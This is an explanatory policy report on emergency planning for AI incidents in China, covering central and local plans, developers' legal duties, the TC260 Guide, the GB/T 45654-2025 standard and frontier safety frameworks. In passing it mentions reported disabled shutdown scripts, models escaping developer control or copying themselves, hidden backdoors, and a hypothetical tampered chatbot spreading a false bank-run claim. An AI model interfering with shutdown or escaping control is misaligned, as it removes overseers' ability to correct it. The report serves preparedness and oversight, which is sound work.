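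Zhang, Kodama and colleagues discuss AI as a cause of emergencies but don't choose between a special and a departmental plan. They accept that the frontier safety policies they propose would mainly help with prevention and monitoring. Response and recovery would need other measures, such as cutting off the computing power that a runaway model needs to spread. Cloud companies would have to do this, possibly across many provinces. A national special plan could assign that task and name the official who gives the order.

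### How the plans could fit together

The options are compatible if each plan has a clearly defined scope. CAC could start by adding an AI annex to the cybersecurity plan, since this would improve the response to the most likely incidents without waiting for agreement on the worst ones. If the annex proved too general, CAC and MIIT could then issue a joint departmental plan for failures at a single AI service.

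The State Council could reserve a special plan for events that those arrangements can't handle. Reasonable triggers would include serious harm in two or more sectors, a model that its developer can't stop, or a credible sign that someone is using a model to make a weapon. The national command body would then take over, and the departmental plan would serve only as instructions for the digital work. Sector plans would explain how to keep trains, banks and hospitals running without the model.

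Neither the law nor the Measures requires this arrangement. Its main advantage is that it applies the State Council's authority to the few events that need it, while leaving regulators free to change the procedures for ordinary incidents. If AI emergencies continue to look mostly like data leaks and software faults, the annex may be enough. A special plan becomes more valuable as the same models spread through more sectors, because a single failure could then require several ministries to act on the same day.

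## Could a province or city adopt an AI plan first?

A province or city could adopt an AI plan before the central government does. Under the local rules, its own government approves a special plan and then files it with the level above, but does not need that level's consent. As of early December 2026, no province, city or district is known to have published such a plan. Recent planning documents from Shanghai and Shenzhen treat AI mainly as a tool for managing other emergencies.

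### The local procedure

Shaanxi's measures follow the national ones closely and use the same article numbers for the main steps. Under Article 18, the local emergency management department compiles a work programme, which the government at the same level approves. The programme is based on the emergencies that are common or likely in the area and on the area's main risks. AI has caused few emergencies anywhere, so supporters of an AI plan would have to argue that AI is one of the main risks. That would be easier in a city with large developers and data centres than in a farming county.

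The local lead department drafts a special plan (Article 19). It then submits the draft to an expert panel, which normally has an odd number of members and at least five, including specialists in emergency management and in the industry concerned. The experts should in principle come from the expert database of that government or a higher-level one. If a city's database consisted mainly of flood and factory specialists, the city would first have to add people who understand AI systems.

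Under Article 25, the emergency management department checks the plan's drafting procedure, its format and whether it fits the overall plan. The drafters attach the department's opinion when they send the plan to the government for approval, and the government's general office or a command body issues the plan. In June 2025, for example, Guangzhou's general office issued three special plans with the city government's consent, including one for accidents at sea and one for pollution from ships.

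The rules for departmental plans vary. Shanghai's Minhang district proposed in its August 2026 draft overall plan that the district government, not the department concerned, should approve these plans.

Shaanxi's filing deadline is the same as the national one (Article 26), but the province also requires the risk assessment, the resource survey and the experts' conclusions to be filed with the plan. A special plan goes to the local emergency management department and to the corresponding lead department one level up. For a provincial AI plan, the department one level up would be the national lead department. Nobody has chosen one yet, though CAC would be the obvious recipient.

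Article 26 also requires Shaanxi's own state-owned groups and the Shaanxi branches of central state-owned groups to file their plans with the authorities. It does not require private companies to do so, although other laws may require some of them to file. A local government might therefore have to ask a private AI developer for its plan.

### How Gansu adds or removes a special plan

Gansu's measures of 2 July 2025 are more explicit about new plans. Under Article 7, the body that would draft a special plan applies to the government at its own level and goes ahead once the government agrees. Removing a special plan follows the same procedure. The government can also order a department to write a special plan that is not in the work programme.

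A department would apply for an AI plan only if it wanted responsibility for it. A provincial cyberspace office might hesitate, because it could end up responsible for failures in hospitals and factories that it doesn't regulate. If no department applied, the provincial government could assign the task to one.

The rule on removing plans makes it less risky for a province to try an AI plan. If the AI plan mostly repeated the cybersecurity plan, the drafting department could apply to delete the AI plan and move its useful parts elsewhere.

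### Shanghai's 2026 revision round

Most of the work is updating old plans. In a March 2026 notice, Shanghai's emergency bureau told lead departments to assess every city special plan issued at least two years earlier by the end of that month. If a plan needed changes or had a new lead department, it was in principle to be revised by the end of the year, subject to the bureau's review. Districts had until the end of December to issue new overall plans, while townships were to start by assessing their plans, risks and resources.

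The two-year interval is fairly new. Shanghai's plans used to be valid for five years, but the city proposed assessing them every two years instead, according to an official explanation of the draft local rules.

The notice lets departments add to their revision schedules after consulting the bureau, so a department could propose an AI annex to an existing city plan partway through the round.

Local drafters also tend to follow higher-level texts closely. When Shanghai's environment bureau rewrote the city's 2016 plan for environmental emergencies, it worked from the 2024 Measures and the 2025 National Plan. It also took account of the national environmental plan and the city's overall plan, both still drafts at the time. Anyone writing an AI plan for Shanghai would have no national model, even in draft. They would have more freedom but might have to rewrite the plan once a national one appeared,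 since a major change in a higher-level plan normally calls for prompt revision.

A province or city still has a reason to start early. Minhang's version of the 2024 Measures came out on 26 September 2025, almost 20 months after the national text, because Shanghai had to issue its own version first. If a national AI plan took as long to reach the districts, local officials could go well over a year without detailed instructions.

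### Plans in the main AI cities

Beijing and Shanghai both have overall emergency plans, and Shanghai's dates from 2025. It is unclear whether either plan mentions AI security. Drafts from two of their districts cite the city plans as a basis and provide some indirect evidence.

The 2026 revision of the emergency plan for Mentougou, a district in western Beijing, doesn't mention AI among its event types or monitoring duties. It makes the district's cyberspace office responsible for coordinating the response to cybersecurity, network data and information security incidents. The district has 20 specialised commands, and the district leader responsible for the relevant field can set up a temporary one for an event that none of them covers. An AI incident that didn't harm networks or data might well need a temporary command.

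Minhang's draft lists 35 types of emergency, from earthquakes to food safety, with a lead department for each, but it doesn't list AI or cybersecurity incidents. The district may still have arrangements for them, because the draft refers to six specialised commands and names only four. The district could easily add another plan, since 闵行区人民政府 (2026) counted 38 special plans there, besides the overall plan and 14 for townships and subdistricts.

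These two drafts are weak evidence about places where AI companies are concentrated. Haidian, the Beijing district where many developers have their offices, would have a much stronger reason than Mentougou to plan for AI.

Shenzhen has yet to revise its overall plan, according to the city's draft emergency management programme for 2026 to 2030. The programme calls for "agile" ways of governing risks from new industries, which could include AI. It also lists computing networks among the infrastructure that needs spare capacity in different places. But the extreme scenarios it would model are typhoons, floods and large power cuts.

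The most likely lead department in Shenzhen is the city's cyberspace office, which already runs a Cybersecurity Emergency Command Centre. 深圳市委网信办's *2025年中共深圳市委网络安全和信息化委员会办公室部门预算* (2025) lists the centre's three sections, which handle public opinion, emergency coordination and reports from the public. None has an obviously technical name, so the centre would probably need outside engineers to contain a faulty model.

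Guangdong and Zhejiang are not known to have published new overall plans since the 2025 National Plan came out, and it is unclear whether Hangzhou, Zhejiang's capital, has.

Shanghai has come closest to announcing a plan for a new technology. In its July 2026 programme for a resilient city, the government promised emergency plans for emerging fields "such as" low-altitude aviation (drones and other low-flying aircraft). That wording could also cover AI, but the programme's section on AI consists of eight projects that use it for tasks such as fire warnings, weather forecasts and accident analysis.

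This reliance on AI could be a reason to plan for AI failures. Shenzhen's draft programme includes a command platform that uses several AI agents to help make decisions and fully automates the chain of dispatch. If the underlying model failed during an emergency, the city could lose part of its command system, so staff would need a way to run the response by hand.

Some related documents are not AI incident plans. Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics in Hangzhou listed network security incidents, including some caused by software faults, as a separate type in its 2022 emergency plan. This type might cover a campus AI system that damaged records. In May 2026, 广西产学研科学研究院 (2026), a research institute in Guangxi, produced a voluntary standard on AI and data security emergencies, but it covers the use of AI to handle incidents and does not address those that AI causes.

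### What a local plan could do

Cities already have plans for emergencies that need not involve physical damage. Shenzhen's financial emergencies plan of November 2024 covers sudden events in financial institutions, markets and infrastructure that threaten economic and social stability. It has four severity grades and provides for an on-site headquarters. The city's 2024 communications plan adds an expert group and an order of priority for restoring services. An AI plan could borrow much of this structure.

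| Task | What a city could arrange | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching people quickly | A handbook with day and night contacts for local developers, data centres and hospitals | Contacts for companies and officials elsewhere |
| Working on site | A headquarters, technical teams and access to the building | National experts for an unfamiliar failure |
| Stopping a system | Orders to local companies and data centres under existing law | Orders to companies elsewhere that host copies |
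| Deciding when to respond | Local response levels and reporting rules | Official severity grades |
| Keeping services running | Manual procedures in local hospitals and transport | Help with national systems, such as payments |

The contact list may be the most useful item and the easiest to produce. A city could put it in a working handbook even if it never adopted an AI plan.

Mentougou's draft offers a practical model for work on site. An overall commander makes the main decisions, the most senior person from the specialist teams usually directs the technical work, and a local official organises support from the surrounding area. In an AI emergency, an engineer from the developer might know the system best. Putting that engineer in charge of the technical work would save time, but the company would then be directing the response to its own failure. A city could avoid this by appointing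 an independent technical commander and requiring the developer's staff to assist.

Shanghai has another option for places with many servers. Under the draft local rules, the lead organisation in an "emergency management unit" (应急管理单元) manages the plans for its own area. Minhang's draft describes these units as specific areas with their own emergency arrangements. The lead organisation writes the plan and only has to file it with the district government. If the authorities made a data centre cluster such a unit, its operator could plan with the power company, the fire service and the businesses renting servers there. The plan would help people isolate machines and preserve evidence, but it would not help a hospital elsewhere in the country.

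### Where local authority ends

A city in charge of an emergency can order a local data centre to disconnect a dangerous system if the law allows the order. But the city's plan can't bind a developer in another province. The 2025 National Plan organises emergency management mainly by territory, which works poorly for a model whose developer, servers and users are in different provinces.

Mentougou district commands the response only to general events, the lowest of the four severity grades. For anything more severe, it works under the city's command, so a district AI plan would matter most in the first hours of a serious emergency. Under the district's draft, the responsible city department starts the response to railway and motorway incidents. Beijing could make a similar rule for AI services that operate across the city.

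Local drafters can't set official severity grades for AI either, but they can decide when their own officials must act. Minhang, for example, treats any event that kills three or more people as a major matter for reporting and response. A city could also require an immediate report whenever a developer loses control of a model.

Cities can cover some of the remaining gaps by cooperating. Minhang's draft allows joint plans with "neighbouring or related" areas, and in its resilience programme Shanghai promises better joint plans across the Yangtze Delta, which includes Hangzhou. Shanghai and Hangzhou could agree on a common report form and recognise each other's technical contacts. Otherwise, a developer with offices in both cities might have to explain the same failure in two ways. Under a joint plan, each government would still be in charge of its own companies.

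If a city lacks the power to stop a service, it needs new legislation. As a special economic zone, Shenzhen has unusual freedom to adapt national rules in local law. Its draft programme proposes using this freedom for narrow safety laws on subjects such as self-driving vehicles, but does not mention general AI models. Shanghai intends to amend its local rules for implementing the Emergency Response Law, and could also use the amendment to clarify what officials can order a developer or data centre to do.

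## What must AI developers already prepare?

Almost every AI developer in China must already have an emergency plan, because the laws on cybersecurity, network data and personal information require one. Those laws deal with attacks, leaks and damaged data, and don't require a plan for a model that behaves dangerously. The TC260 Guide and a national standard for generative AI services cover more of the ways AI systems fail, but both are recommendations.

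### Duties in binding texts

The Emergency Response Law doesn't require AI developers to write a plan, since they are not among the high-risk businesses it names. But it gives every organisation duties that are hard to carry out without one. Each must form a full-time or part-time response team from its own staff (Article 39). Anyone who discovers an emergency, or abnormal signs that one may be coming, must report it immediately (Article 60), and late, false or incomplete reports are forbidden (Article 61). The authorities can also demand information they need for the response (Article 83), which for an AI company could mean conversation logs or records of an agent's actions.

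Article 27 of the amended Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to have an emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents, to deal promptly with security flaws, viruses and attacks, and to activate the plan and report when an incident occurs. A "network operator" is anyone who owns or runs a network or provides services over one. This includes a laboratory that has not yet released a model, although its plan would only have to cover threats to its network. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as major power or payment systems, must also hold regular exercises.

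The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. Concordia AI pointed out that it gave AI developers no new duties, so the higher fines matter more to them. A company without a plan can expect an order to correct the problem, a warning and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If it refuses to correct the problem, or if its failure harms network security, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Serious consequences such as a large data leak raise the maximum to 2 million yuan, and the loss of a critical system's main functions raises it to 10 million.

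The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, require anyone who processes electronic data over a network to have a plan for data incidents. If an incident harms people, the company has to tell them what happened and what it has done about it. Even before any incident, Article 10 requires a company that finds a flaw or similar risk in its product or service to act at once, and to report the risk within 24 hours if it endangers national security or the public interest. A developer could reasonably read this to cover a released model whose safeguards users can easily remove. It is much less clear that the article covers an unreleased model, which isn't yet a product or service.

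The Personal Information Protection Law requires a plan for personal information incidents and has the largest fines of the group. A chatbot company with annual sales of 2 billion yuan could be fined 100 million yuan in a serious case. None of these laws appears to require a separate document, so a company can probably write one plan that covers all three kinds of incident.

| Text in force | Whom it binds | Emergency duty | Main penalties |
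|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | Every organisation, though only listed high-risk businesses must write a plan | Assess hazards, form a response team, report, limit the damage | Closure, loss of licences and fines of up to 1 million yuan if neglect leads to a relatively large or worse emergency |
| Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Write a plan for cybersecurity incidents, start it and report | Fines from 10,000 yuan to 10 million yuan, depending on the consequences |
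| Network data regulations | Anyone who processes network data | Write a plan for data incidents, start it, report and tell those harmed | Those in the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Anyone who processes personal information | Write and carry out a plan for personal information incidents | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases |
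| Generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI to the public | Stop and remove unlawful content, correct the model, report | Those in other laws, or else warnings and suspension of the service |

### Rules written for AI services

The generative AI measures in the last row are the main Chinese rules for chatbots and image generators. CAC and six other departments issued them on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August (陈晓霞, 2023). They require a provider to act when its service produces unlawful content, but don't require a written plan. They also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they don't cover a dangerous model in a laboratory.

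Newer measures cover "human-like" services such as AI companions. CAC and four other departments issued them on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to sustain an emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main requirements as content rules, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and stronger protection for minors and elderly users.

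CAC's December 2025 draft of these measures would have required providers to have plans for major risks and procedures for emergencies. For violations, it would have applied the penalties in existing laws or, where those laws set none, warnings and suspension of the service. A companion app's provider is also a network operator, so it needs a cybersecurity plan in any case.

It can be hard to tell which company must act. In a journal article on regulating these services, 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026) criticise the measures for leaving the position of the regulated parties unclear. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Suppose a companion app uses another company's model and begins encouraging users to harm themselves. The app's staff can suspend the conversations, but only the model's developer may be able to correct the fault. Both companies would need to specify in their plans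 who contacts whom.

A company that offers an application to the public must complete its own registration and security assessment, even if it builds on someone else's model. The Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau said after its 2026 inspections that the registration of an underlying model doesn't exempt a company that uses it, according to 每经网.

The bureau also warned companies about rules that exist only on paper. If a company cannot prove it carried out a rule, inspectors may treat the rule as evidence of poor management. A plan that a developer copied from a template and never used could therefore count against the developer.

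Ethics reviews might bring emergency planning into research as well. Ten departments issued trial measures on AI ethics reviews on 2 April 2026, with immediate effect, as 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, report. The earlier draft required companies and universities that create AI models to set up an ethics committee or use an outside one, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

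China's 2023 general rules on science ethics require applicants to submit an emergency plan with their assessment of a project's risks. If AI committees follow the same practice, a developer would have to think about emergencies before training a model. But the committees would focus mainly on ethical risk and would have no power to coordinate an outside response.

### What goes into a company's plan

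The 2024 Measures apply to companies as well as government bodies, but contain no penalties. Article 16 lists eight things a company's plan should focus on. The Measures don't explain how these apply to AI, so the right-hand column below is an inference.

| Item in Article 16 | What an AI developer could write |
|---|---|
| People responsible for the response | Who can switch a model off at any hour, and who replaces that person |
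| Monitoring of hazards | Alerts on unusual output, stolen accounts and changes to the model's files |
| Main tasks | Contain the fault, find the cause, keep essential customers running |
| Reporting | Regulators' and customers' contact details, with a deadline for each |
| Warnings and response | Which signs start which level of response |
| Handling measures | How to block an account, restore an earlier version or suspend the service |
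| Evacuation | Ways out of the data centre if there is a fire or a failure of the cooling system |
| Use of resources | Clean backups, spare servers and outside specialists |

Evacuation will matter less to most AI companies than to a chemical plant, but they can adapt the idea. For example, a hospital that depends on a model needs a way to move its work elsewhere when the developer shuts the model down. The developer could agree on the steps with the hospital beforehand and include them in the plan.

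The Measures let companies match their plans to their size and hazards. A small company with one AI writing assistant might need only a few pages, while a cloud company with thousands of customers would probably need separate plans for its data centres, its models and the services that run on them.

### Signature, disclosure and filing

Article 25 requires the head of the company to sign the plan, which the company then issues in its own name. This makes it harder for a chief executive to claim later that the plan was the security team's responsibility. The Measures leave other approval details to the local government and the industry's regulator.

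Under Article 28, the company must disclose its plan within 20 working days of issuing it, both to its own staff and to other organisations and areas that an emergency might affect. A factory can usually identify its neighbours, but a developer's model may be running in hospitals, banks and schools across the country. Under a natural reading of the article, the developer would at least inform its business customers. The article doesn't require companies to publish their plans, although government bodies must normally publish theirs.

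The filing rules in Article 26 cover centrally owned enterprises but not private companies. A centrally owned group must file its overall plan with MEM and its plans for particular emergencies with the national lead department, while its subsidiaries file with local authorities. Among the AI companies mentioned so far in this field's standards work, China Mobile must file because it is centrally owned, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are private and so are not covered.

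Other rules could still require a private developer to file its plan. Article 27 requires the responsible State Council departments and provincial governments to set up filing systems, and local departments to supervise how organisations use them. A province could include private AI companies in its system, though Shaanxi has not. CAC or MIIT could also add a filing duty through sector rules.

### The TC260 Guide's categories and levels

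The secretariat of TC260 issued the Guide, as the entry in China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) shows. It is a "practice guide", which has a lower status than a national standard. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025), the Guide is meant to help providers carry out the 2023 generative AI measures and is also for government departments that handle incidents.

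MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the Guide sorts incidents into ten categories. Concordia AI describes only three of them: content security, data security and cyberattacks. The full list probably follows GB/T 20986-2023, China's general standard for cybersecurity incidents, which also has ten categories. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) supports this inference by reporting that the Guide considers causes, threats, methods of attack and harm, much as the general standard does.

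| Category in the general standard | Possible incident at an AI service |
|---|---|
| Malicious programs | A downloaded plug-in contains a virus |
| Network attacks | An attacker alters the model or floods the service with requests |
| Data security | Conversations leak, or someone poisons the training data |
| Information content | The service spreads unlawful material or explains how to hack a system |
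| Equipment failure | A cooling fault stops a group of servers |
| Improper operation | An employee uses an account without permission |
| Security weaknesses | Engineers find a serious flaw in the software that runs the model |
| Abnormal behaviour | Traffic or attempts to gain access rise without explanation |
| Force majeure | A flood cuts power to the data centre |
| Other | An incident fits none of the categories above |

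The examples for attacks, data and content come from Concordia AI's account of the Guide, and the rest are inferences. "Abnormal behaviour" in the general standard means network activity, not model behaviour. A provider could still use that category, or "other", to record an agent acting outside its task.

Providers judge an incident's severity by the importance of the affected service and data, the business loss, and the harm to society. The general standard uses the same three criteria and combines the first two, so a serious loss to an especially important system is a major incident, as is an especially serious loss to an important system. Harm to society can raise the level by itself.

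Level 1 is the most severe. Concordia AI gives the example of AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data would be Level 2. Levels 3 and 4 are for "significant" and "general" incidents. Providers should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately, while Level 4 incidents go through routine reporting.

These levels are useful for a company's internal decisions, but they don't replace official grades. A leak rated Level 2 under the Guide could fall into a different grade under MIIT's data plan, where the grade depends on how many people are affected. The company would have to meet the deadlines in the binding rules, whatever level it chose.

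### What a provider should do in each phase

Much of the Guide covers preparation. A provider should have a general strategy, a detailed management plan, and measures for each category and level of incident. It should also set up an incident response team, decide when staff must pass a problem to someone more senior, and hold training and drills.

The technical preparations include a knowledge base of security risks, lists of keywords that may indicate harmful content, secure settings, data protection and defences against attack. The Guide also recommends working with outside organisations. A small developer might arrange for a security company to help at night, since its own team could be two or three engineers who also have other jobs.

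In the **monitoring and early warning** phase, the provider monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters (weights), as well as the traffic on its systems. Automatic alerts should warn staff when something looks wrong. An unexpected change to the weights can reveal tampering before users notice harmful output.

During the **response**, the team first assesses what has happened and how serious it is. It then starts the relevant plan, investigates, deals with the incident, restores the service and tests it. Concordia AI mentions suspending the service and retraining the model as ways to contain an incident. The provider should notify regulators of significant incidents during this work.

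The team needs evidence to investigate. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but a log of connections may not show why a model gave a particular answer. To explain the answer, the provider would also need the model's version and instructions, and a sample of the conversations. Conversations often contain personal information, so the plan should specify who can read them and when to delete them.

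During **review and improvement**, the provider audits how it handled the incident and updates its strategy, manuals and training. It should also share what it has learned and run simulations. Sharing may be difficult because a detailed account could reveal a weakness that other companies haven't fixed. The provider could first send the account to regulators and other affected developers, then publish it later.

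### How the Guide changed from the draft

The basic design was in place by December 2024. MLex's *China's TC260 issues draft guidelines for generative AI security-emergency response* (2024) describes a draft with ten types of incident and four grades, as in the final version. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024) gives the consultation period as 18 to 31 December, which left companies little time to test the proposed categories on real incidents.

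TC260 dated the final text 15 September 2025 and released it a week later. Published summaries of the two versions don't show a major change in approach, though the wording may differ.

Concordia AI presents the Guide as evidence that China is adapting emergency management to AI, as Xi asked in April 2025. The draft came out four months before his speech, so the speech can't have prompted the project, though it may have given TC260 more reason to finish it.

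China is also promoting this type of guidance abroad. In August 2026, MIIT was among the sources of a revised draft at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, on managing security incidents in generative AI services (*2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management*, 2026). An ITU recommendation would also be voluntary, but it could help developers in different countries use similar terms when they report a shared problem.

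### GB/T 45654-2025

GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out basic security requirements for generative AI services. It has more practical force than the TC260 Guide because it supports the registration of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A developer that ignored it might have trouble registering a public chatbot.

The document's drafters came from government laboratories, universities and companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and China Mobile. Its short main clause on emergencies, Section 5.3, requires a provider to test and monitor its service regularly, have emergency management measures for the model, and deal promptly with security problems. The provider should then improve the model, for example by training it on better instructions.

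Several other requirements would help in an emergency:

- regular checks for hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it receives a particular signal
- separation of the systems that train the model from those that serve users
- backups of data, models, software frameworks and tools, with a strategy for restoring them
- a new security assessment after any important update
- enough staff to watch over a service of that size.

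The standard has special rules for models that run on phones or other devices. The device needs a security module that keeps logs, and the developer must send users a fix when it finds a flaw. If users go a long time without installing a major update, the developer should remind them several times. Correcting these models is slower than correcting one on the developer's own servers, because a device that is offline won't receive the fix.

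An annex explains how assessors can check all this. For emergency measures, they look for documents and for records of problems the company has handled. For backups, they check that the files exist and that any faults were fixed promptly. A service must meet every expected result to pass an item. The annex doesn't tell assessors to watch an emergency exercise, so a company with good paperwork could pass this part even if its team had never worked together under pressure.

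CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation of the standard, includes a note questioning whether China can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models. This concern is reasonable for requirements such as a new assessment after every important update, but backups and an emergency contact list cost much less, and companies have commercial reasons to keep them.

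### Example: someone tampers with a chatbot

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou has a chatbot with 20 million users. At 2 a.m., an attacker uses an engineer's stolen password to replace the model with an altered copy. The copy answers most questions normally but tells people who ask about a certain bank that the bank has run out of money. By 6 a.m., the claim has spread widely on social media, and customers are queuing outside branches in two cities.

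**Detection.** The company is most likely to catch this attack by monitoring the model itself, as the Guide recommends. If it compares the model file in use with an approved copy every few minutes, an alert could wake the duty engineer shortly after two. Filters on users' questions wouldn't catch the attack, because the questions are ordinary, and a keyword filter on the answers might also miss it.

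The response team assesses the event as a network attack that has also caused a content incident. The business loss is still small, but the possible harm to society is large, so the team provisionally chooses Level 2. The Guide recommends an immediate report at that level. CAC's binding rules on cybersecurity incidents also apply, and the company contacts the police because someone has broken into its systems.

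**Containment.** The duty engineer suspends the chatbot and cancels the stolen password. If the team restored the model before cancelling the password, the attacker could replace it again. Before deleting anything, the engineers copy the altered model, the access records and the relevant conversations. The company posts a correction and calls the bank, which has to deal with the queues.

**Recovery.** The team restores the model from a backup that it knows was made before the attacker got in. It then has to test the service. In the test described in GB/T 45654-2025, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and a service passes if at least 90% of its answers are acceptable.

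That test alone would not have exposed the altered model. If only five of the 1,000 questions had triggered the false claim, the model would have scored 99.5%. The team therefore also needs to compare the restored files with the approved version, check for backdoors and ask many questions about banks.

In its review, the company finds out how the attacker got the password and whether anyone ignored an early alert. It might require two people's approval for any change to the model and add the false bank claim to its tests. If customers run their own copies, the company has to check those too. Finally, it updates the plan and tells staff what has changed.

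Most of this response would work under existing rules. The law requires the cybersecurity plan and the report to regulators, while the Guide and the standard supply much of the technical advice. Contact with the bank is the least certain part, because none of these texts clearly calls for a chatbot company to plan for a bank run.

### What the Guide leaves thin

The Guide is much weaker on severe risks from the most capable models. Concordia AI found only brief references to AI-enabled cyberattacks, and nothing on other dangerous kinds of misuse or on loss of control. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) describes the Guide in its title as a content control standard, though it acknowledges that the Guide also covers other risks. That description is a little narrow, since an incident response team and automatic alerts are useful in many kinds of emergency.

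TC260 already knew about the risks missing from the draft Guide, since the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework had included a loss-of-control scenario three months earlier, in September 2024. The drafters may have wanted to start with incidents that companies were already seeing. That was a sensible place to begin, but it leaves developers without official advice on the incidents they have the least experience with.

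The severity tests don't suit a danger that has not yet caused harm. If a chatbot gave someone useful help with a pathogen, the company would lose no money or data. A cautious provider could choose a high level because of the possible harm to society. Another might record the same conversation as a Level 4 content incident and report it later, even though an immediate call could have helped the police find the user.

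GB/T 45654-2025 has a similar gap. It lists 31 security risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy, unreliable medical information and content that promotes terrorism. The list omits help with making biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. A model could pass the standard's output test without anyone having checked for either risk.

The Guide also fits poorly when a developer finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, as do the government's cybersecurity and data plans. The response team could still help, but the Guide's incident categories and reporting steps were written for providers whose services people already use.

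Suspension and retraining also have limits, because they work only when the developer controls every copy of the model and the model doesn't interfere. TC260's Framework 3.0 warns that developers can't repair every copy of an open-source model at once. It also reports disabled shutdown scripts, which suggests that a model might interfere. The Guide came out a year earlier, and as far as is publicly known, TC260 has not revised it to address these problems.

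## What would a developer's plan need for a catastrophic failure?

A plan for a catastrophic failure has to take effect before anyone is harmed, for example when a test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon. No binding Chinese text is known to require AI developers to plan for this, and the TC260 Guide barely covers it. The most detailed proposal for closing this gap comes from Zhang and colleagues, who want regulators to register a model only if its developer has a frontier safety policy and has tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

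### Safety policies as a condition of registration

Zhang and colleagues define a frontier safety policy as having four parts: a list of dangerous capability thresholds, the safeguards planned for each, a commitment to test for those capabilities, and contingency planning for emergencies. The core idea is what the analyst Holden Karnofsky calls an "if-then commitment", a rule that if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place. People who disagree about how soon a catastrophe might happen can still agree on such a rule. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

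Chinese regulators could conveniently add this requirement to the existing registration and security assessment of influential public chatbots. Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety policy, with several thresholds beyond what the current model can do, to the documents that a company keeps under GB/T 45654-2025. They would also add catastrophic risks to the standard's tests. Developers might, for instance, have to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations on every new frontier model and report the results.

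The proposal does not specify who would set the thresholds. Developers could choose their own, as California's law allows, or regulators could require particular safeguards at particular levels. Zhang and colleagues also suggest writing the duty into a future AI law, which would be a firmer basis than a recommended standard.

TC260 has already considered some of the risks that its 2025 standard leaves out. In a February 2024 draft of the basic security requirements, it told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

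Registration lets the regulator refuse a model, which a voluntary policy doesn't. However, registration happens shortly before public release, and a model could escape or be misused by staff while it is still in the laboratory. To address this risk, a policy would also have to cover the developer's later, unreleased models, and regulators would need the power to check compliance.

Zhang and colleagues match their proposal to the four phases of Chinese emergency management. Setting thresholds and safeguards belongs to prevention. Repeated testing belongs to monitoring and early warning, much as seismologists watch for earthquakes. For the last two phases, they suggest other measures:

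- In the response, the developer would restrict or suspend access to the model, including for its own staff, and report to the authorities. Experts vetted beforehand could help with repairs.
- In recovery, the developer would hold a "blameless" inquiry, which looks for causes without punishing the people involved, and then update its safeguards.

As a small precedent for suspension, they cite Google's February 2024 decision to pause Gemini's generation of images of people. That case shows that a company can withdraw a feature quickly when the model does not resist.

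They also write that thresholds would trigger the planned safeguards automatically. In practice, somebody has to decide whether an unclear test result counts. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, so it switched on stronger protections as a precaution. A Chinese developer could write the same rule into its plan, so that serious doubt triggers the safeguards just as a positive result would.

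### Yellow lines and red lines

The nearest thing to a Chinese template is the voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 and updated to version 2.0 in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts version 2.0 to models whose weights anyone can download. It comes from Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer formerly called Zhipu.

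A red line is an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The developer then places each model in one of three zones.

| Zone | General treatment | Treatment when the developer wants to publish the weights |
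|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish, if the risk stays acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and require authorisation | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or offer the model only through the developer's servers while deciding |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

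The thresholds for publishing a model's weights should depend partly on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can absorb the harm. Tse and colleagues say that a model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together outpace society's ability to absorb the harm. A model that finds software flaws would therefore be more dangerous in a country where hospitals are slow to install patches.

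This is a sensible way to think about risk, but it is too open-ended to use in an emergency. An engineer on night duty can't estimate society's resilience. The developer would need to do that work beforehand and specify which test results should trigger which actions.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes Shanghai AI Laboratory's first round of tests, in which no model crossed a red line. No model reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most reached the one for persuasion. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated that analysis in February 2026.

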